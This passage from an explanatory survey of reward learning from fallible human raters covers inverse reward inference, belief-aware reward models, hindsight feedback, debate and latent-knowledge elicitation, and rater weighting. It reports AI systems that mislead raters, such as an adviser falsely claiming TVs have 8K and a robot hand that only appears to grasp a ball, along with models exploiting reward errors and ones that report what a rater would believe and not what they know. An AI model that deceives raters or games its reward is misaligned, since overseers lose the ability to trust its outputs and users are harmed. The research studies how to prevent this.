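We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the walker is equally likely to prefer noodles or the café, and that there is a 50 percent chance the walker believed the noodle shop was open. Someone who wants noodles and believes the shop is open takes the long route 90 percent of the time, and anyone else takes it 10 percent of the time. A walker who prefers noodles would then take the long route half the time on average, so

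$$P(\text{prefers noodles} \mid \text{long route}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.83$$

The observer also becomes 83 percent sure that the walker thought the shop was open. If the observer had initially given that belief only a 10 percent chance, the probability that the walker prefers noodles would be 64 percent. If the observer had been certain that the walker knew the shop was closed, the probability of a noodle preference would have stayed at 50 percent, and the observer would have seen the long route as a random mistake.

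Evans and colleagues compared their program with people. Forty participants wrote explanations of the walk past the noodle shop, and their three most plausible kinds of explanation, which included the false belief, matched the program's. In another test, a walker chose a donut shop twice and the café once, in situations where the donut shop was sometimes a temptation on the way. The program estimated a 59 percent chance that the walker really preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 participants thought so too, which is not a clear majority given the 7-point margin of error. By contrast, a program that did not account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts.

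The comparison shows that the program makes some of the assumptions that people make about each other. But if people misjudge the walker, a program that matches their judgments is wrong too. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison as a priority for future work.

Misidentifying a person's error can also do harm. Shah and colleagues point out that a program might attribute the student's lateness to overvaluing immediate pleasure, and conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI that acted on this conclusion might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

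### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a rater will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the values inferred from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be small or very large.

Their negative result concerns people who act within a continuous range, such as someone steering a vehicle. For any set of recorded actions and any model of the person, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are very far from the ones the model infers. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the recorded actions. These changes cover a tiny part of the range, so the person and the model remain close overall, but every recorded action is misleading. Hong and colleagues consider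 such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

Their positive result excludes these sudden spikes. It assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to values, so that, for example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where θ* stands for the true values and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the behaviour points more sharply to one set of values. The formula limits the square of the error, so a developer has to cut D to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

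In experiments with simple grids and a spacecraft-landing game, which included data from real players, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred values. But the guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks it. They also assume that a correct model would identify a single set of values, which excludes the kind of ambiguity that remained in the CUDA example. And a small error in the values can still lead an AI to act badly in a situation that magnifies it.

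According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), however, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of people's behaviour almost always leads to wrong conclusions about their values, even with unlimited data. The usual model, which treats mistakes as random slips, still identifies the best course of action if people take the best action more often than any other. It can therefore work for careless raters, but not for raters whom a confident tone persuades 73 percent of the time.

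Later work adds that accurate values on the training data may not be enough. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 result by Lukas Fluri and others showing that a learned measure of value can have a low error in training and still produce a poor policy, because optimisation takes the AI into situations that the training data rarely covered. A better model of the rater doesn't by itself prevent this, which is again over-optimisation.

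A mistake that the developer understands can even help reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, which reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from this person than from the rational one.

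### Learning the error from tasks with known values

A developer who can't describe the raters' errors in advance may still be able to measure them. If the developer knows which answers are good in some comparisons, they can see how the raters go wrong there and apply the same correction to other comparisons.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that experts have judged equally good, and choose the more confident one 88 percent of the time. With β at 1, the confident tone adds about 2 points. In a new comparison, 73 percent of raters choose the confident answer, which gives it a lead of about 1 point. Subtracting the 2 points for tone leaves it 1 point behind, so the plainer answer is better. Ferrara and colleagues found that raters' choices alone can't separate a shared bias from an answer's real score. The experts' judgments resolve this problem by providing the missing information.

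Shah and colleagues tried a more general version on their simulated walkers. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known values to learn how the walkers planned, then used it to infer the values behind another 1,000 examples. There were 12 kinds of walker, half of which also made random slips. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an AI earned by using the inferred values.

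| Simulated walker | Network assumes no errors | Network assumes only random slips | Network learns the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Gives in to temptation, with slips | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident, with slips | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Overconfident, no slips | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |

Learning the errors was best on average but not in every case. The network also planned inaccurately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning formula, the result for an error-free walker rose from 86.9 to 98.1 percent, and they concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered results more than learning the errors raised them. But the exact formula assumed a nearly perfect walker, and the result was only 8.7 percent for one who made random slips. Since real people make slips, the learned version looks better than that conclusion suggests.

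Schwarzer and colleagues' method, supervised reward inference, trains a network to infer a person's values directly from their behaviour, without using a planner. One part of the network turns several examples of the person's behaviour into a short numerical summary of what the person seems to want. Another part uses that summary to predict how good any given situation is for that person. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the known values.

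They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently capable network, the predictions approach the average of all the values that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how likely each is. If people who act a certain way want one thing in 80 percent of cases and another in the rest, the network gives the two goals weights of 0.8 and 0.2. No method can do better on average with the same evidence, but this one still can't resolve an ambiguity that the behaviour leaves open.

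The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm on 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations of known value. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but in the examples it only gestured toward the goal and never picked anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, an AI trained on the inferred values scored 0.82, and one trained on the true values scored 0.90. Three methods that imitate behaviour scored 0 or less.

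The method can also learn from behaviour that is consistently wrong. Some examples showed an arm reaching toward a point at a fixed offset from the goal, or toward its mirror image, and the network learned to correct for these errors. The method can therefore handle an anti-rational person once the values in some tasks are known. On the walkers' grids, supervised reward inference came close to the maximum for every type of walker and did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' method in all 12 cases.

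However, it needs a lot of labelled data. With 80 training tasks and 100 known situations in each, the score was 0.50 for reaching a point and 0.02 for moving an object. When the known situations didn't cover everywhere the AI might go, the network sometimes gave high values to the wrong places, and the AI exploited these errors.

Both studies used simulations, in which the researchers chose the true values. With real raters, someone has to find the right answers to some questions, and the raters have to make the same mistakes on those questions as on the ones that matter. Shah and colleagues call the second requirement a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

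Comparisons with known answers may also be the easier ones. Suppose a confident tone adds half a point on questions that raters can check, but 2 points on questions that they can't. In the earlier example, a correction learned from the checkable questions would reduce the confident answer's lead from 1 point to half a point, even though that answer is really 1 point worse. Developers can reduce this risk by including questions that experts took a long time to settle, but they can't include questions that nobody has settled.

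### The robot hand that seemed to grasp the ball

Lang and Forré's proposal relies less on getting the model exactly right. They first simplify what the developer has to know. Instead of a probability for every possible history, as in the belief matrix, the rater has beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether a program runs or a robot is holding a ball. If R_f is how much the rater values feature f, the true value of a history s and the rater's verdict on an observation o are

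$$G(s) = \sum_f \lambda_f(s)\, R_f, \qquad V(o) = \sum_f \epsilon_f(o)\, R_f$$

Here λ_f(s) is the feature's actual strength, and ε_f(o) is the strength the rater believes it has. The values R_f are the same in both sums, so a developer can learn them from the verdicts and then apply them to what really happened.

The robot hand shows how this works. Suppose there are two features, "the hand is holding the ball" and "the hand is in front of the ball without holding it". In a video filmed from the front, the hand is only in front of the ball, but the rater thinks it is holding the ball and gives the video 10 points. Ordinary training credits those 10 points to putting the hand in front of the ball. If the developer knows what the rater believed, the equation is instead

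$$1 \times R_{\text{hold}} + 0 \times R_{\text{front}} = 10$$

and holding the ball is worth 10. This verdict contains no information about the other feature. Now suppose the rater also sees a video filmed from the side, in which the gap between the hand and the ball is obvious, and gives it 0. Then R_front is 0. Applying both values to what really happened in the first video gives 0 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the behaviour that earned 10 points from the rater now gets no reward.

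### When the rater's beliefs are varied enough

The side view was necessary because the front view gave one equation for two unknown values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the verdicts determine the value of every history. This holds whenever the features of every possible history can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the rater believed in.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice judges four stories, and her verdicts depend on four features. The table shows how much of each feature she sees in each story.

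| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only solution to these four equations is that Alice values rule-breaking at −2, a non-linear plot at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. Anyone who can recognise these features can predict how much she would like any other story. Without the third story, the developer couldn't tell how she feels about scariness. But if the developer already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the other three verdicts would be enough.

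In another example, a person reviews computer code and overlooks a security flaw. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any of the code, their verdicts are equally consistent with flaws being bad, harmless or good, so the learner may end up rewarding flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer notices a flaw removes the ambiguity. This works even if the reviewer still overlooks the flaw in the original code, as long as the developer knows they overlooked it.

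Raters don't have to understand everything they judge. But for every kind of fault the AI might commit, they must sometimes believe they have found a case of it.

### A model that only has to cover the true one

A developer can't list the features a rater actually uses, so Lang and Forré ask only for a belief model that covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any values the rater might have, it can reproduce both the rater's verdicts and the true values of all histories. It can use different features from the rater's, and many more of them.

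They prove that a covering model gives the right answer if it is also complete. Because the model covers the true one, at least one setting of its values matches both the verdicts and the true values. Completeness means that all settings that match the verdicts agree on the value of every history, so all of them must be right.

A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a simulated hand and a button on a grid of four squares, which the rater sees only from below. The rater values a scene and its mirror image equally, but the developer's model treats the two as different. Some scenes look identical to their mirror images from below, so the model could reward pressing the button in one position and penalise it in the mirrored position without changing any of the rater's verdicts. The ambiguity disappears if the developer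 assumes that mirrored scenes have equal value. A broad model therefore still requires some assumptions about the rater's values, though they can be much weaker than a full description of the rater's errors.

### Building the model from an AI system

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large AI model, such as a language model, which turns its input into a long list of internal numbers. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, which is the relationship covering requires.

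The procedure has three steps:

1. An adapted version of the AI model reads what the rater saw, and its internal numbers stand for what the rater believed.
2. The developer finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the rater's verdicts.
3. The original model reads the full record of what happened, and the developer applies the same weights to its internal numbers to get a score.

The adapted version has to miss what the rater missed. If the rater simply couldn't see part of what happened, hiding that part from the model is enough. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only the rater's view during training and the full record when it scores.

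A rater who saw everything but didn't understand it is harder to imitate. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training, when it was less capable. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to think like a person might give a person's answers while its internal numbers still represent the truth, and the developer would then credit the rater with knowledge the rater didn't have. Other researchers have found cases in which a model's internal numbers indicated that a statement was false even though its output presented the statement as true.

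The proof also assumes that the developer knows the rater's verdicts as numbers, but RLHF usually records choices, which show only the differences between verdicts. This leaves a constant unknown, which does no harm if the features of every history add up to the same total. A language model's internal numbers generally don't add up this way, so the guarantee no longer holds, and only experiments can show how much this matters.

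Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and reports no such experiments. They recommend starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the researchers know, and comparing the method with ordinary RLHF while varying how much the raters can see. They also suggest testing the imitation step separately, by translating the adapted model's internal numbers into readable features and checking whether these match what a rater noticed. Even if the imitation works perfectly, the method can't learn the value of a fault that raters never notice, so a developer may first have to help them notice it.

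## Giving raters the missing facts before they judge

A developer can also give raters the missing facts before they judge an answer. If a rater reads the clinical trial that an answer misreports, nobody has to work out afterwards what the rater wrongly believed. But the developer may not have the missing facts either, and whoever supplies them can mislead the rater.

### Judging an answer by its outcome

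The quality of many answers depends on what people later do with them. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may find a chatbot helpful, buy the set it recommends, and discover at home that the picture isn't 8K. If the developer asked for a rating at the end of the conversation, the exchange is recorded as a success in the training data.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace this error to the timing of the feedback. At the end of a conversation the shopper can only predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction rosier by exaggerating. They therefore distinguish two ways of valuing advice. In simplified form,

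$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s m(s)\,U(s)$$

Here, s is a possible state of the world, such as the TV having 8K or lacking it, and U(s) is how well the shopper does in that state by acting on the advice. b(s) is the probability the shopper assigns to s after the conversation, and m(s) is the probability assigned by a model that simulates what happens next.

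Suppose a suitable TV is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The shopper wants 8K, but the TV lacks it. If the chatbot falsely claims that the TV has 8K and the shopper is 90 percent convinced, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the shopper rates the false answer higher. Once the shopper knows the outcome, the false answer is worth −1, so the shopper rates the honest answer higher.

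Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and it would mean letting people act on bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what follows, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The rater sees the simulated outcome along with the conversation, and compares it with another conversation and its outcome.
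4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way, with a reward model or with DPO.

### Why a rough simulation can be enough

A simulator makes mistakes, but the chatbot's wording doesn't affect them if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A more persuasive lie would raise the shopper's belief in the 8K feature from 90 percent to 99, but it wouldn't change the simulator's error rate. Suppose the simulator is wrong about the feature 20 percent of the time. The false answer is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, compared with 0 for the honest answer. The honest answer is worth more on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

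Consistent mistakes in the simulator can still do harm. If it wrongly showed every TV from one brand as having 8K resolution, the chatbot would learn to recommend that brand. The method removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead the rater, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors.

The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping the simulation after N steps. If γ (gamma) is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it, and the reward at any step lies between r_min and r_max, the difference in value behind the rater's choice is wrong by at most

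$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1 point, the limit is 9 points if the rater sees no later steps, 3.1 if the rater sees ten and 0.05 if the rater sees fifty. The formula covers only the steps the rater hasn't seen and doesn't account for errors in the simulation.

### Shoppers before and after they learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The adviser could see a table of prices and features for three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations, so none of the training feedback came from people.

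They measured true utility by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,800 when a suitable product was available for $1,400 scored 0.78. The table gives results for one shopping adviser trained with a reward model, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

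| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Given before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Given after an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Given after an outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The adviser trained on immediate feedback had nearly perfect ratings but did its customers more harm than good. In one conversation, none of the three televisions had 8K, but it told the customer that two did. The adviser trained with hindsight said that none did. The last row shows that using a much weaker simulator lost only a small part of the benefit, which supports the argument about rough simulations.

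The researchers then tested two shopping advisers on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
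|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see no meaningful difference between the two advisers. With about 100 people for each, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05 points. Among people who used the ordinary adviser, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so even a very large number of them would have done little to identify the bad advice.

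The purchases were imaginary, and a single fact determined whether each had gone well. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise an adviser that had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product. Advice about a career or a course of treatment has consequences that branch and take years to appear. Liang and colleagues expect such cases to need simulations that adapt to the situation, but they haven't built any.

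### What raters believe about the AI's abilities

A rater who can foresee the consequences of an action may still misjudge how well the AI will cope with them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other, a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If raters prefer it because they assume perfect driving, but the trained car makes mistakes, their choices will have trained it to take the road where those mistakes are fatal.

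One of the paper's examples shows how much depends on this belief. A safe action is worth 0. A risky action leads to a further decision, which is worth 10 if the AI gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If the AI gets it right with probability p, the risky action is worth

$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10$$

A rater who thinks the AI is right 80 percent of the time values the risky option at 6 and chooses it. If the AI is right only 40 percent of the time, that option is worth −2 and the rater should have chosen the safe one. The rater was wrong about how often the AI is right, but their values and view of the events were fine.

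Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ (delta), the trained AI's expected total is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

below what it would have been with ideal beliefs. With γ at 0.9, an error of 2 points can cost up to 20, because the AI may return to the same situation and repeat the mistake. The proof assumes that raters make no random slips and that the trained AI obeys every recorded preference exactly, which real training doesn't achieve.

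Raters are choosing what the AI should learn, so they should judge with the best version that training could produce from their choices in mind, even when that differs from the AI as it is today. If the AI can learn anything, and the choices are unlimited and error-free, raters should assume it will behave perfectly. They shouldn't assume this of a car with a poor turning circle, because training can't change how tightly the car turns.

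In a simulation, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200 each. The researchers made the agent move at random some of the time, and varied how often the simulated rater thought it did so. When the agent made no random moves, a rater who knew this trained it to an average of 7.9 points, and one who thought half its moves were random trained it to 3.5. When half its moves were random, a rater who knew this trained it to −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who assumed there were none. But when 10 percent of its moves were random, the rater with the correct belief did worse, training the agent to 1.5 points, compared with 3.1 for one who assumed there were none.

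The researchers also tested whether information changes real people's choices. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Each participant then judged 15 pairs of clips of the car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash leaned further toward caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either.

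The study recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the checks, and the final comparison used 46 in each group. It excluded answers that participants gave with less than extreme confidence, so the videos' effect on ordinary, less certain choices is unknown. The study also doesn't show that the videos improved anyone's choices. Showing one crash is as selective as showing one good drive, and a developer who showed raters only crashes would train an overcautious car.

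Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations, such as a restricted turning circle. They also suggest collecting choices in rounds and showing raters clips of the current version between rounds. They caution that raters may need technical knowledge to use this information.

### Teaching raters what to judge by

Two raters with the same facts can also answer different questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

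Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. On path A, it spends three moves collecting two coins and ends up seven moves away. On path B, it spends three moves driving straight toward the destination and ends up three moves away. Path A scores higher within the clip, with −3 + 2 = −1 point against −3 for path B. But path B reflects better decisions, because a vehicle that continues well from the end of each path finishes with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 points on path B and −1 − 7 + 50 = 42 on path A.

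A clip's partial return is the score within it, and its regret is the amount lost through poor decisions. Here the regret is 2 for A and 0 for B. Most training methods assume that raters compare partial returns. If they compare regret instead, the reward model will treat a choice of B as evidence that coins are bad, or that the road to the destination is rewarding in itself.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting raters to fit the model, whereas earlier work had changed the model to fit raters. They taught every participant the game's point values beforehand, so the experiments changed only how people used those values.

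Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen while they chose. With about 40 people per group, choices moved significantly toward whichever quantity participants saw, even though nobody had told them to use it. The method isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate the quantity wouldn't need the rater.

Other participants learned to work out either partial return or regret, and practised with feedback. This training also worked for both quantities, with only ten people per group. The researchers then trained more people in the delivery game and had them judge clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rules. Only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. That group also had less room to improve, because untrained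 people already tend to judge by regret.

**Rewording the question.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or decision-making. With nine people per group, the question about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift toward partial return. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a wording meant to move people toward one quantity moved them significantly toward another.

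Most of these changes also led to better reward models, meaning that an AI trained on the learned scores played nearly perfectly more often. Training people in partial return was an exception, because their choices matched the assumed rule closely but produced worse reward models than the choices of untrained people. A rater who follows the assumed rule perfectly can still leave out information the learner needs, as with the unresolved ambiguities in the CUDA example.

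The difference between the two quantities largely disappears when raters compare single chatbot answers, which is still how developers collect most preference data for language models. It matters more for agents that work through many steps, where a rater may see steps that look productive but don't advance the task.

### Critiques and debate

None of this helps if only the AI has the missing facts. In that case, a developer can ask an AI system to point out what is wrong with an answer. In the medicine example, a critique might read: "The cited trial found no benefit; see its results section." The rater then only has to check one passage instead of searching the whole paper.

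Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in the summaries than people working alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to review computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63 percent of the time, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

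Invented flaws are a serious problem when most answers are sound. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain an error, and a critic flags 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the sound ones. It flags 8 flawed answers and 18 sound ones. A rater who trusted every critique would reject more good answers than bad, so the critique helps only if the rater can check it.

Debate is meant to make checking easier. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge can focus on the points in dispute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The judges couldn't see the passage, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the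 right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that judges became less accurate when a single model learned to argue for its own answer. In an earlier experiment with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time after hearing both sides, and 74 percent after hearing one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

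These gains were measured on questions that a quotation can often settle. In a dispute over whether a trial was well designed, the judge may hear two plausible experts and have no passage to check. Two debaters trained on the same data may also miss the same error.

### Asking the AI what the rater cannot see

Critiques and debate show raters only what the AI systems put into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. In their 2021 report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of getting at such knowledge.

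In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The people would see the same picture whether or not the diamond was there, but the AI may have internal information that distinguishes the two cases. They want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on what it knows.

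One approach is to train the AI to answer questions whose answers people can check. The AI could do well in this training either by reporting what its internal information indicates or by predicting what a person would conclude from the camera. These methods give the same answers whenever the camera is accurate, so the training data can't show which one the AI is using. They differ only when the camera misleads, which is when people need the answer.

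Given the silent installation log, an AI that had learned to predict the rater would report no failure, because a trusting rater would infer that there was none. Lang and Forré's belief model has a similar difficulty in reverse, since it needs an AI whose internal numbers reflect only what a person noticed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods and described how each could produce the wrong kind of answer. A developer could expose an AI that merely predicts the rater by using a few cases where the developer secretly knows the truth, such as a staged theft, provided that the AI couldn't recognise them as staged.

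### Experts and AI models as raters

Developers can hire raters who already know the subject, or use an AI model as the rater, instead of informing the raters they have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests both options on whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another, a question with no answer key.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them judged the proposals for each of 45 prompts, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. This took each researcher about 30 minutes per prompt, or 90 hours across all the researchers, and produced 92 comparisons clear enough to use. In contrast, raters in the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games took three to five seconds per choice.

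Expertise alone didn't produce agreement. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of colleagues who had judged the same proposals 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, but these made up less than a fifth of the total. Discussion and strong confidence were both necessary, and agreement after discussion was only 49 percent across all confidence levels. Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals to differ by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale, which raised estimated agreement on the final set to 77 percent.

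Recordings of the discussions show how much disagreement better information could remove. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one didn't know about earlier work, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing. Clearer writing and a list of related papers would help with these. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, which only experiments could settle. In 21 percent the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which no fact about the proposal would have changed.

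AI models agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with each other. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring only 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting. Some errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to, and hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt.

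With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by 5 points, so the ranking of the models means little, but none of them came close to 77 percent.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. The labels are also opinions, so if a model disagreed with the experts because it had noticed a flaw they missed, the test would mark it wrong. The scores measure how well a model predicts expert approval, and nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

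An AI rater is easier to justify when some of its judgments can be checked against a known answer. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, the simulated rater's verdict depended largely on whether a product had a listed feature, and the 200 human shoppers later confirmed that its feedback had produced a better adviser. A developer has no such check for research proposals and has to decide which of several disagreeing experts to believe.

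## Weighting raters by knowledge and consistency

When raters disagree and nobody has the right answers, a developer can still estimate how reliable each rater is from the pattern of their choices. Someone who often agrees with the others is probably more reliable than someone whose choices look random. Several methods use this idea to give raters who seem more reliable more influence over the reward model. This weighting works well against carelessness, but it can also reduce the influence of a rater who disagrees with the others because only that rater checked the source.

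### Reliability without an answer key

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It starts with a guess at the right answers, scores the raters against that guess, gives higher-scoring raters more weight, and uses the weights to improve the guess.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each compare the same ten pairs of AI answers. All three agree on five pairs. Ben alone disagrees on two, Cal alone on another two, and Ana alone on one.

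1. **Guess the answers.** The majority vote settles every pair.
2. **Score the raters.** Ana agrees with the majority on nine pairs, and Ben and Cal agree with it on eight each.
3. **Reweight.** A rater who is right with probability p shifts the odds by p/(1 − p). Ana's vote is therefore worth 9 to 1, and Ben's and Cal's are worth 4 to 1 each. On the pair where Ana is outvoted, Ben and Cal together have 4 × 4 = 16 against Ana's 9, which gives Ana a 9/25, or 36 percent, chance of being right.
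4. **Repeat.** Ana now earns 0.36 of a point for that pair instead of 0, while Ben and Cal earn 0.64 instead of 1. The other pairs also give partial credit, and the new scores lead to new weights.

| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cal's | Chance that Ana is right on the disputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
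| Final | 95% | 72% | 72% |

By the fourth round, the method favours Ana's choice over the majority's. Ana agrees with each of the others on seven pairs, but Ben and Cal agree with each other on only six. Two people flipping coins would agree on about five. If Ben and Cal are often wrong, and on different pairs, their agreement against Ana is more likely to be a coincidence.

Ten pairs are too few to rely on. If Ben had agreed with the others on one more pair, he and Ana would have had equal scores, and Ana's choice would have lost on the disputed pair. The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, meaning that knowing Ben is wrong about a pair doesn't help predict whether Cal is.

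*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the full version to preference data. Each rater has a table, rather than a single accuracy figure, showing how often they vote for the first answer, the second or a tie, given which answer is really better. It can show, for example, that a rater calls a tie whenever the choice is difficult.

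Huang and colleagues then train the AI with a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Ordinary training treats a vote of 3 to 2 like a vote of 5 to 0. With five equally reliable raters and a typical setting of their formula, the close vote gets a weight of 0.53 and the unanimous one 0.98. The weight never falls below 0.5, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods that ignore reliability.

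### A rationality parameter for each rater

A reward model can include reliability directly by giving each rater s a separate rationality parameter, β_s, in the Bradley-Terry model. During training, each choice then moves the two scores apart with a force of

$$\beta_s\,(1 - P)$$

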